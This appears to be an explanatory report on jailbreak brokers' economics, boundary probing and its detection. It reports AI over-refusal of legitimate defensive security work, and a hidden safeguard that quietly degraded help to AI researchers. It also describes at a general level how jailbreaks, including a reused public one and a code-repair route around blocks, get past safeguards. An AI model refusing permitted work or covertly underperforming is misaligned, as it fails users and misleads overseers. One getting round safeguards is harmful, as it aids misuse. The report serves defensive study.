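Neither measure counts harmless requests, so a provider could get a perfect result on both by refusing everything. The Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, addresses this by combining a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). One of the index's five tests uses common jailbreaking techniques. The company runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a determined attacker could. The index suits a business choosing a model, but a good score doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

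All these results also go out of date. SecureBio, a group that tests models' biological risks, repeatedly put the same questions to models already in use (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). In early November, the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%.

### When resale pays

Resale pays when the money from sales before the provider repairs the weakness exceeds the cost of finding it:

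price × number of buyers before repair > cost of discovery

All the numbers in this table are invented. Every buyer pays once, at a price of $50 net of the cost of serving them. The number of buyers before repair is the number arriving each day multiplied by the days until repair.

| Case | Cost of discovery | Buyers a day | Days until repair | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1,000 | 5 | 10 | $2,500 | $1,500 profit |
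| Dearer discovery | $5,000 | 5 | 10 | $2,500 | $2,500 loss |
| Faster repair | $1,000 | 5 | 2 | $500 | $500 loss |
| Fewer buyers | $1,000 | 1 | 10 | $500 | $500 loss |

In the starting case, the seller breaks even on the fourth day. If the jailbreak costs more to find, revenue stays the same, but the seller would not break even until the twentieth day, long after the repair. A seller with a bigger market could still cover the higher cost, since 25 buyers a day would bring in $12,500 before the repair.

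Cutting repair time to a fifth reduces revenue from a single jailbreak as much as cutting the number of buyers to a fifth, but the effects differ for a seller who always wants a working jailbreak to sell. With five buyers a day, that seller's revenue over a 30-day month is $7,500. If repairs take ten days, the seller needs three jailbreaks a month, which cost $3,000 in total. If repairs take two days, the seller needs 15, which cost $15,000. With only one buyer a day and ten-day repairs, the cost is still $3,000 but revenue falls to $1,500. Faster repair makes the seller pay for discovery more often, so it hurts most when discovery is expensive.

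Every new customer adds suspicious requests to the provider's records, which may lead the provider to fix the jailbreak sooner. A seller might therefore do better by charging a few customers a high price. One buyer willing to pay $20,000 would cover the cost of finding a jailbreak when fees from hundreds of ordinary subscribers would not, so the model gives little reason to think that cost would deter well-funded groups. The model also doesn't apply to people who share jailbreaks for free.

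At $50 a sale, two customers would cover the $58 that FAR.AI estimates it costs to get around Grok 4.5's safeguards. Covering its $14,200 estimate for a better-defended model would take 284 customers, more than a quarter of the roughly 1,000 users Group-IB counted across the criminal chatbots it found. Labour costs would raise the number of customers needed in both cases. Subscription sales to ordinary criminals therefore look easy to sustain on a weakly defended model and difficult on a strongly defended one, unless the seller has a cheaper way of finding jailbreaks than FAR.AI's.

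Providers can fix a weakness quickly when somebody reports it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that one early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when the separate classifiers were switched off. With the full safeguards on, the model refused throughout. The report dates the preliminary findings to October 30 and the arrival of updated versions to November 6. OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. This was a private test before release, and a provider that has to discover a broker's jailbreak for itself will presumably take longer.

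### One weakly defended provider

A buyer usually wants a task done and doesn't much care which company's model does it, so the cost that matters is the lowest among all the models good enough for the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three models can do a job and that getting past their safeguards costs $100, $10,000 and $10,000. The buyer still pays $100 if the two careful providers make their safeguards twice as expensive to get past, but pays $10,000 if the careless provider catches up with them.

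*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that an attacker could jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, in about 15 minutes. When tested through its maker's paid service, the model refused every harmful request made directly. But each of the three jailbreaks tested succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain, including biology, and the model kept nearly all its ability. The quickest took so little time because it was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged.

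Cheap access to weakly defended models limits what a broker can charge for access to a better-defended one, since customers will pay only for the extra ability. Strong safeguards still restrict access to tasks that weakly defended models can't do, which may include the most dangerous ones. But the number of such tasks shrinks each time a weakly defended model improves.

A weakly defended provider also helps brokers stay in business. The service that Ciancaglini and Sancho examined hid which models it was using. A seller like that can move customers to another model when one provider fixes a weakness, and the customers may never notice. For the seller, "days until repair" means the time until no suitable model remains vulnerable, so one slow provider can undo much of the benefit of faster repairs by the others.

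FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up of defences that leading developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services. That would give the makers of Grok and Gemini a commercial reason to catch up, but it would not affect models that criminals run on their own machines.

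## How does boundary probing differ from ordinary misuse, research and blocked legitimate work?

Ordinary misuse means seeking or using a model's help for a harmful purpose without trying to defeat its safeguards. A misuser wants the answer, so a refusal is a failure, whereas a boundary prober wants to know how the safeguard behaves and can learn from a refusal.

Probing doesn't require a harmful purpose. Ana, who tested the publisher's reading assistant, didn't want to spoil anyone's book. Many people with no interest in safeguards also leave records that look like probing, because they tried again after a block interrupted their work.

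### Five users who meet the same refusal

Suppose five people ask the reading assistant about a detective novel. A reader asks outright who the murderer is. Ana tries different ways of asking to find one that works. A tester hired by the publisher does the same and will report any that work. A bored customer has heard that people can trick the assistant and spends ten minutes trying. A librarian asks whether the book contains a suicide so that she can warn borrowers. The assistant refuses because her question touches on the plot, so she rephrases it.

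All five may see the same refusal message. The table sets out the general version of each.

| User | Wants to learn or obtain | What the provider can observe | Whose records look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct misuser | Help with a harmful task | Plain requests for disallowed help | A curious user's, or a professional's if the task has a legitimate use |
| Prober | Which requests get past the safeguard, for personal use or for sale | Many versions of a request, and checks on whether a success repeats | An authorised tester's, and at first a blocked professional's |
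| Authorised tester | Where the safeguard fails, so that the provider can repair it | The same as for a prober, plus any registration or report | A prober's |
| Curious user | What the model will do | Well-known tricks and odd questions, usually over a short time | A direct misuser's, or a prober's early attempts |
| Blocked professional | Help with legitimate work | Refusals in one subject, rewording, then ordinary work once an answer arrives | A prober's or a direct misuser's |

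These are tendencies, and a person can move from one row to another. A direct misuser who responds to a refusal by looking for a way around the safeguard has started probing. Curious users are especially hard to place because people now use "jailbreak" loosely. *RICoTA* (2025), a study of real conversations in which users tested a chatbot, notes that the word began as a technical term for getting around restrictions on private systems and now covers a much wider range of behaviour.

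A provider can recognise an authorised tester only if the tester has contacted it. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, but a researcher may test for weeks before submitting anything. Even a well-known tester's motives can be unclear. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that it remained unclear why Amazon decided to test Fable 5's safeguards and when it first told Anthropic what it had found.

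### Why one refusal reveals little about intent

Defenders and attackers often need to use the same words. Someone trying to remove malware has to ask how it works, as does someone who wants to copy it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models they studied refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

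Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When they reworded the first group to leave it out, refusals fell to 13.7%. They counted vague answers as refusals. Their models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current products.

Claims of authorisation are still hard to judge, though, because an honest defender and an impostor can type the same sentence. A model that trusts these claims more will turn away fewer defenders but help more impostors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the newer model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5.

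A refusal also depends on how cautiously the provider has set its classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, says the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If a safeguard blocks almost everyone who raises a subject, a refusal gives almost no information about the person beyond the subject they raised. Earlier messages might give more, but most classifiers cannot use them, according to *Conf-Guard* (2026), which presents a method that follows whole conversations.

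### Four signals of probing

Stronger evidence comes from a series of requests. Four features of the series carry information, though each can have an innocent explanation.

Persistence after a refusal makes idle curiosity less likely, but a professional with a deadline may want an answer as badly as a criminal does. Refusals also tend to cluster by subject. Campbell and colleagues compared each request in their collection with the ten closest to it in meaning. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of an answered one. Someone who works all day in one sensitive subject could therefore collect a long run of refusals without trying to bypass any safeguards.

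Rewording a request while keeping the same aim is closer to the definition of probing, since it amounts to an experiment on the safeguard. But most people also reword a request when they think they have been misunderstood. Rewording would have helped the student defenders, because leaving out the mention of authorisation lowered the refusal rate for the same tasks. It matters whether the changes serve the work. A professional is likely to explain the job more fully or settle for part of it, while a prober may make changes only to see how the safeguard responds. Elaborate wording alone is weak evidence of probing, because Creo and colleagues found jailbreak attempts no more complex than other conversations.

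Requests that span unrelated harmful subjects are harder to explain innocently. Few jobs require help with explosives, pathogens and malware in the same week. A person with one harmful project also has little reason to ask about so many subjects, but someone checking whether a jailbreak is universal has to try it on many of them.

This signal is imperfect too. To compile FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues used harmful requests from five domains, so their records probably looked much like those of a broker checking a product before sale. An account that many people share, like the relay that Storm-2139 ran, can show the same spread of subjects even when no single user is probing. Someone who wants only a narrow jailbreak may stay on one subject.

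The fourth signal is interest in the block itself. A prober may ask which rule applied, or repeat a request that has already succeeded to see whether it still works. A professional who gets an answer usually goes back to work, but Ana learned the culprit in one novel and went on to the next. Some interest in how a model works is harmless. Anthropic publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, that Claude receives before a conversation, and doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them.

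Blocked users have good reason to ask why they were blocked, but answering them also helps probers. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when critics discovered that it had designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. The company apologised and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and produce very few false positives.

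Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, argues in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the presence or absence of a denial probably leaks information. A provider that is honest with its users about blocks can't avoid giving probers some feedback, even if it doesn't explain its refusals.

The signals are more useful in combination because their innocent explanations differ. A deadline can explain why someone persists and rewords a request, but not why they ask about five kinds of weapon. Curious people may ask about that many subjects, but they seldom keep trying for weeks. But an authorised tester may show all four signals for the same reasons as a prober, so the provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as the tester's registration, to tell them apart.

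### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request

The harm from misjudging a user depends partly on what the user asked for. Cybersecurity requests are hard to judge because much of the work is dual use, meaning that the same help can serve attack or defence. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

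| Category | Anthropic's reasoning | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It offers attackers far more than defenders | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Professionals do it routinely, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, a trial attack to find weaknesses | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
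| Low-risk dual use | It serves defence more than attack | Finding a vulnerability that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | It has little or no potential for abuse | Debugging | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

The categories classify requests regardless of who is asking. A consultant hired by a bank to attack its network and a thief who wants to rob the bank may need the same help. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its classifiers can't establish either from the request, so Fable 5 blocks both people.

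How alarming a request sounds does not reliably indicate its category. Analysing malware and configuring a firewall both count as benign. Yet in the competition data, the 2024 models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack, the two highest rates for any task.

The line between high-risk and low-risk work also changes. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk unless other widely available models could find it too, so some requests should become less sensitive as those models improve. Anthropic can also change its rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the version released in September 2026 may look for software vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still redirect penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models. A developer could have been refused repeatedly in August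 for work that Fable 5.1 allowed in September. Anyone judging that developer's history needs to know which rules applied at the time.

### The safety margin and what a jailbreak reaches

Anthropic explains its safety margin with a diagram that arranges requests along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. A perfect classifier could start blocking exactly where harm begins, but real classifiers misjudge some requests, and people disguise harmful requests to make them look closer to the harmless end. Anthropic therefore starts blocking some way into harmless territory, and the margin is the band between that point and the start of real harm. A harmful request will still be blocked if its disguise shifts its apparent position only slightly.

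The publisher could do the same by blocking every question about the last third of a novel, although only the ending needs protection. This would catch more disguised questions about the murderer, but it would also block questions from a reader who had lost track of the plot in chapter 20.

A jailbreak's importance depends on whether it gets beyond the margin. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous requests just beyond it. In the publisher's case, a minor jailbreak would get the assistant to discuss chapter 20 but not to name the murderer. Both of Ana's jailbreaks, the narrow harmful one and the universal one, went beyond the margin to the ending. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor.

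Minor jailbreaks make probers harder to find. If the librarian rewords her question until the assistant answers, she has done what a minor jailbreak does, and the publisher's records may not show any difference between the two. A provider therefore can't treat getting past a safeguard as proof of probing.

### A developer with vulnerable code

Suppose Mira maintains the software for an online shop and has inherited code she thinks is unsafe. In June 2026 she asks Fable 5 to review it for security problems, and the safeguards block the request. She then asks the model to repair the code, which it does. She turns the results into test scripts by hand to check that the repairs work.

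Amazon's researchers followed much the same sequence in the work that led to a temporary US government order on Fable 5. Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to read their report, describes the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

Mira's first request is hard to categorise because a security review is low-risk if other tools could find the same flaws and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. Nobody knows which is true until a model has examined the code, so a classifier that checks the answer has more information than one that sees only the request.

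The repair looks benign, since that category includes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities. But the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses. The tests are more sensitive, because a test that tries to trigger a flaw can resemble a proof of concept, code demonstrating that the flaw is exploitable. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on proofs of concept, which security teams often use to understand and fix vulnerabilities. Developing exploits is in the high-risk category. Mira's afternoon of maintenance could therefore fall into three of the four categories.

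She persisted after a refusal and changed her wording while keeping the same aim, which are both signals of probing. But she stayed within one subject and showed no interest in the block itself. That fits a blocked professional, but it also fits a thief examining code stolen from a shop. Knowing who owns the code would help to tell them apart, but the provider usually can't check this, and anyone can download open-source code.

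Her next requests would be better evidence. The innocent explanation becomes more likely if she moves on to another part of the shop's software, and much less likely if she tries the same change of wording on unrelated forbidden subjects. She could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted defenders access to certain models with reduced safeguards.

Moussouris does not consider the Amazon technique even a minor jailbreak, saying of repairing code and testing the repairs, "That is not a guardrail bypass." In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. Moussouris and Anthropic both regard the work as routine defence, so they disagree mostly about whether to call it a jailbreak. The provider still has reason to care about the technique, because the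 researchers learned that changing the form of a request changed how the safeguards responded, and a prober could use that knowledge for something worse.

### Do wide margins create the behaviour they are supposed to catch?

Mira changed her wording only because the safeguards had blocked an honest request. Moussouris objects to wide margins on behalf of users like Mira. Anthropic's post-Amazon classifier wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging, which Luta Security calls the daily work of defence. Wide margins also lead honest users to rephrase, which fills the provider's records with false signs of probing and makes real probing harder to detect.

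The evidence on how often this happened with Fable 5 is mixed. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Artificial Analysis tested the model on a broad set of economically useful tasks and found that it handed about 8% of them, mostly science questions, to a weaker model.

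The security company Endor Labs, however, tested Fable 5 on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks and found no safety refusals. This matches the Amazon researchers' experience that the model would repair code it wouldn't review. The burden may have fallen mostly on people whose requests sounded like security research, which would explain why specialists complained so loudly.

Anthropic defends wide margins most fully in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Sometimes the dangerous work and the useful work are the same, as when the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that can make fine distinctions takes time to build, and Anthropic says that waiting for one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.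 Blocking almost all biology at launch let it release the model for everything else. Blocked users still got an answer, though from a weaker model.

Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards. In August 2026 it began sending about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. In September it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, partly because it had begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities. Commercial pressure may have played a part. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. But Anthropic kept a wide margin on Fable 5.1, citing its greater cyber capabilities, and the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those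 on Opus 5.

These reductions partly support both sides. Anthropic did treat the broad setting as temporary, as it had said it would. But the size of the biology reduction suggests that most of the original blocks resulted from an early release and that a better classifier could avoid them. The figures come from Anthropic, which says that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but doesn't say how often it misses such research. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts and use a standard format to report how easily people can get past their safeguards. Outsiders could then see whether a provider had reduced false positives by improving its classifier or by letting more harmful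 requests through.

A more precise classifier would also make probers easier to pick out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 professionals and 10 probers are repeatedly blocked in a month. Probers are about 1% of the people whose records look suspicious. If a better classifier spares 85% of the professionals and none of the probers, 150 professionals remain and the probers' share rises to about 6%. Vetted access has a similar effect, because it removes known professionals from the suspicious group. However, Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, and their developers would still have to reword their requests.

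## How is probing detected in one request and in one user's history?

A provider can look for probing with stateless detection, which evaluates each request or conversation alone, or with stateful detection, which evaluates a request together with earlier ones. Because probing is a series of experiments, a stateless detector can only flag a request that asks for something harmful or is worded like a jailbreak, and can't tell that it is part of a series. Stateful detectors often start from scores for single requests, so they carry over any errors in those scores.

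### Text classifiers

The most familiar stateless detector is a text classifier. Its developers collect prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, and train a model to score new prompts. They then choose a threshold, and the classifier flags every prompt that scores above it. Lowering the threshold widens the safety margin because the classifier flags more prompts.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

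In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on public collections of about 1,500 jailbreak prompts and 13,700 ordinary ones. A simple method based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.954 and missed 15.1% of the jailbreaks. The best classifier, a version of the small language model BERT retrained for the task, reached 0.997 and missed 1.7%.

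In that test, the classifier's training data had included every kind of jailbreak. To estimate how well it would detect a new kind, the researchers removed all examples of one kind from the training data, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the removed examples. They did this for each of the five kinds with enough examples. The classifier missed none of the jailbreaks of two kinds, 4% of two others, and 8% of the kind that least resembled the rest.

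A new kind of jailbreak is probably harder to catch than that. Three of the five kinds belong to one family, so when one of them was left out, the training data still held close relatives. Another classifier, a little over 80% accurate, had sorted many of the prompts by kind, so some examples of the kind left out may have stayed in the training data. The jailbreak prompts also had a recognisable style, with frequent mentions of OpenAI, ethics and guidelines. A classifier can learn that style without learning much about harm, and it would then have little basis for flagging a prober's request that reads like an ordinary question.

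A classifier has more evidence if it reads the model's answer as well as the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, compared a pair of separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single classifier that read each answer in the context of its request. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the single one. That is about half the rate, though two successes are too few to fix the ratio precisely. The single classifier also cost 50% more to run.

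### Detectors that read a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A small classifier can learn to estimate from these numbers whether a request is harmful, because they carry information about the text's meaning. Engineers call such a classifier a "probe", but it is unrelated to boundary probing, so the term "activation detector" is clearer here.

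Activation detectors add little computation because the model has already done most of it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best detectors performed about as well as a language model instructed to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers then combined the two, using the detector's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

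Google has since put activation detectors into Gemini. Detectors trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, but the improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. An activation detector monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger text classifier for a combined decision. When Sharma and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system in their first paper. Those figures include requests that deserved a refusal, so the false-positive rate must be lower. The activation detector's scores also agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Mixing types of detector therefore makes stacked safeguards somewhat less likely to fail on the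 same inputs.

University researchers have found similar signals in small open models. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) showed that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts form separate groups in a model's inner layers. When they used this separation to skip the most affected layers of one model, they blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts but also disrupted the model's behaviour on 6% of harmless prompts, a false-positive rate that few providers could accept.

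The newest detector of this type comes from the company Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which an AI agent carried out tasks for a user. It updates its score with every word, so it can raise an alert while the model is still answering. They set one threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions and a stricter one to flag at most 1%, then tested both on new sessions.

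| Result on new sessions | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 65.0% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 80.2% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, main test | 5.44% | 0.98% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, ordinary coding | 0.56% | 0.09% |

At the looser threshold, a general-purpose language model reading the same text caught 72.7% of harmful passages. The activation detector lost its advantage on isolated requests, where language models caught more of the harmful ones with the same small number of false positives.

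Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded jailbreaks from Gray Swan's automated attacker. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker, unlike a real prober, had no feedback from the detector when it made those attempts.

This detector retains information within a conversation but not between conversations, so it is still stateless in the sense used here.

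### An AI judge with a list of techniques

A provider can also ask a capable model whether a conversation looks like a jailbreak attempt. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tested whether a taxonomy of known jailbreak techniques would help. They had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack a small Italian language model in two-hour sessions, producing 1,364 conversations. They used these conversations and the existing literature to build a taxonomy with seven families of technique, such as persuasion and impersonation.

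They then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded and asked it to name the technique or label the conversation benign. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 as jailbreak attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. The taxonomy added 13 detections and lost two, and GPT-5 missed 18 attempts both times.

A gain of 13 detections against a loss of two is unlikely to be luck. But all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate, and a judge that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary conversations or only more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak.

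GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. In a second test, it identified on average 22% of the families present in a conversation when it worked without the taxonomy and 26% when it had it. A provider could therefore make some use of such a judge to select conversations for closer review, but couldn't rely on the judge's labels to track a technique across conversations.

### How stateful detection began

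Stateful detection comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can sometimes alter a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing but the classifier gives the wrong label. Attackers who can't inspect the classifier have to probe its boundary by sending one altered picture after another and learning from the labels that come back.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that black-box attacks involve long runs of nearly identical pictures, and proposed to detect the run instead of the individual picture. They trained a network to measure how similar two pictures are. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes the method, the detector stores recent pictures, finds the few closest to each new picture, and flags the new picture if their average distance from it is below a threshold. The method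 easily detected the best attacks of its day, but Chen and colleagues also described a general way for an attacker who knew about it to respond.

Two later papers describe the detector's limits. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the detector's designers had applied it only to small collections of images. It also reports that comparing images took so much computation that the detector cleared its memory after every detection, and so flagged only a small proportion of the images in an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch. A detector that counts looser resemblances as suspicious catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users.

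The idea is harder to apply to language. Two requests with the same purpose may share no important words, and an honest user like the librarian may send two similar requests. Detectors for language models therefore need to measure harm or purpose as well as resemblance.

Detecting probing across a user's history also requires a record of what that user has been trying to do. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a detector that compares each prompt with a growing store of past attacks and harmless prompts. This helps it recognise an attack that resembles an earlier one, but it doesn't track individual users.

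### A buffer of one user's most suspicious requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a detector that keeps a record of each user's requests. It is meant to catch people who spread a harmful task over many requests that look harmless one at a time. Detectors that judge each request separately do badly against this. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the separate parts of a harmful task. Retraining it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

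Their stateful detector works in five steps:

1. The provider links each request to a user, normally through an account.
2. The retrained Llama Guard scores every request for harm.
3. The system keeps up to 30 of that user's highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however long ago the user sent them.
4. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the whole buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse.
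5. The judge labels the user harmful or benign, and the system refuses all further requests from a user it has labelled harmful.

The third step matters most. Suppose the publisher's reading assistant has room for only three requests per user, and Ana sends these seven. The scores are invented.

| Order | Ana's request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks outright who the murderer is | 0.9 |
| 2 | Asks for a summary of chapter 1 | 0.1 |
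| 3 | Asks about the ending in another way | 0.7 |
| 4 | Asks for similar novels | 0.0 |
| 5 | Tries a third way of asking about the ending | 0.6 |
| 6 | Asks when the author was born | 0.0 |
| 7 | Asks how long the book is | 0.0 |

If the assistant keeps the three requests with the highest scores instead of the three latest, the judge reads three attempts to learn the same thing rather than one odd question and two harmless ones.

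Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users, each with 10 to 400 past requests. They tried two judges, the retrained Llama Guard and Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model almost nine times as large.

| Judge | AUC on single requests | AUC on users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Llama Guard 3 (smaller) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B (larger) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

With the buffer and the larger judge, a randomly chosen harmful user would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 86 times in 100. The larger judge did worse than the smaller one on single requests, so the history seems to help most when the judge can reason about how the requests fit together. Both judges date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better with the same buffer. The buffer adds little storage or computation, since the provider stores a few requests per user and runs the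 judge once for each new request.

The method still makes many errors. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are harmful, fell as harmful requests made up less of a user's history. This matters in practice because real accounts contain a lot of ordinary work.

A buffer of this kind also collects the most alarming requests from harmless users. A malware analyst who has sent 5,000 requests will have 30 that sound alarming, and the buffer leaves out the routine work that would explain them. The harmless users in the experiment asked technical questions about biology and security, which makes the comparison fairer than one with people asking for recipes. But the researchers assembled those users' histories by random sampling, so they lack the projects and deadlines of a real history, which can make an honest user look more or less suspicious.

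The experiment was also about harmful users, who are not always probers. Of the four signals of probing, the buffer should capture rewording and a spread of harmful subjects quite well. It could easily miss a user's interest in the block itself, because a question such as "which rule did I break?" isn't harmful and would get a low score. A provider that wanted to detect probing would have to score requests for signs of it, and would probably want to store its refusals alongside the requests.

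### TwinGate

The buffer depends on the provider knowing which requests come from the same user. This assumption fails when someone spreads activity over several accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each new request with a shared memory of all users' earlier requests, without using any information about who sent them.

TwinGate has two encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how close two texts are. The first is an ordinary encoder that measures similarity of meaning. The researchers trained the second to place the parts of one harmful project close together even when they have no topic in common. Training pulled harmful requests with the same purpose together and pushed them away from harmless ones. It did not pull harmless requests toward anything, which kept ordinary traffic from forming clusters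 of its own.

TwinGate first uses the ordinary encoder to check whether an incoming request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate copies the earlier decision, so that a popular harmless question doesn't start to look like a coordinated campaign. If it doesn't, TwinGate uses the second encoder to find the closest earlier request and blocks the incoming one only if the two are close enough. It then adds the request and the decision to its memory.

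Sun and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests, including parts of about 8,700 harmful projects. They kept the test projects out of the training data. TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful projects while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at part 2.65, so a user typically got one or two answers before it. Requiring two close matches instead of one reduced the share of projects caught from 77% to 73% and delayed the average first block to part 3.40. A rival detector that checked a fixed window of recent requests wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

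The system is also fast. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of decisions took less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter constraint. One 40-gigabyte processor can hold about 6 million past requests, and a large provider would reach that limit quickly. Keeping every request would also be bad for privacy. Merging similar old entries reduced the memory to a quarter of the traffic with little loss of accuracy.

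In a live test, TwinGate cut an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to about 9%. It stored each failed attempt, which gave it more to compare with the next one. Attackers with complete knowledge of the system succeeded at most 18% of the time.

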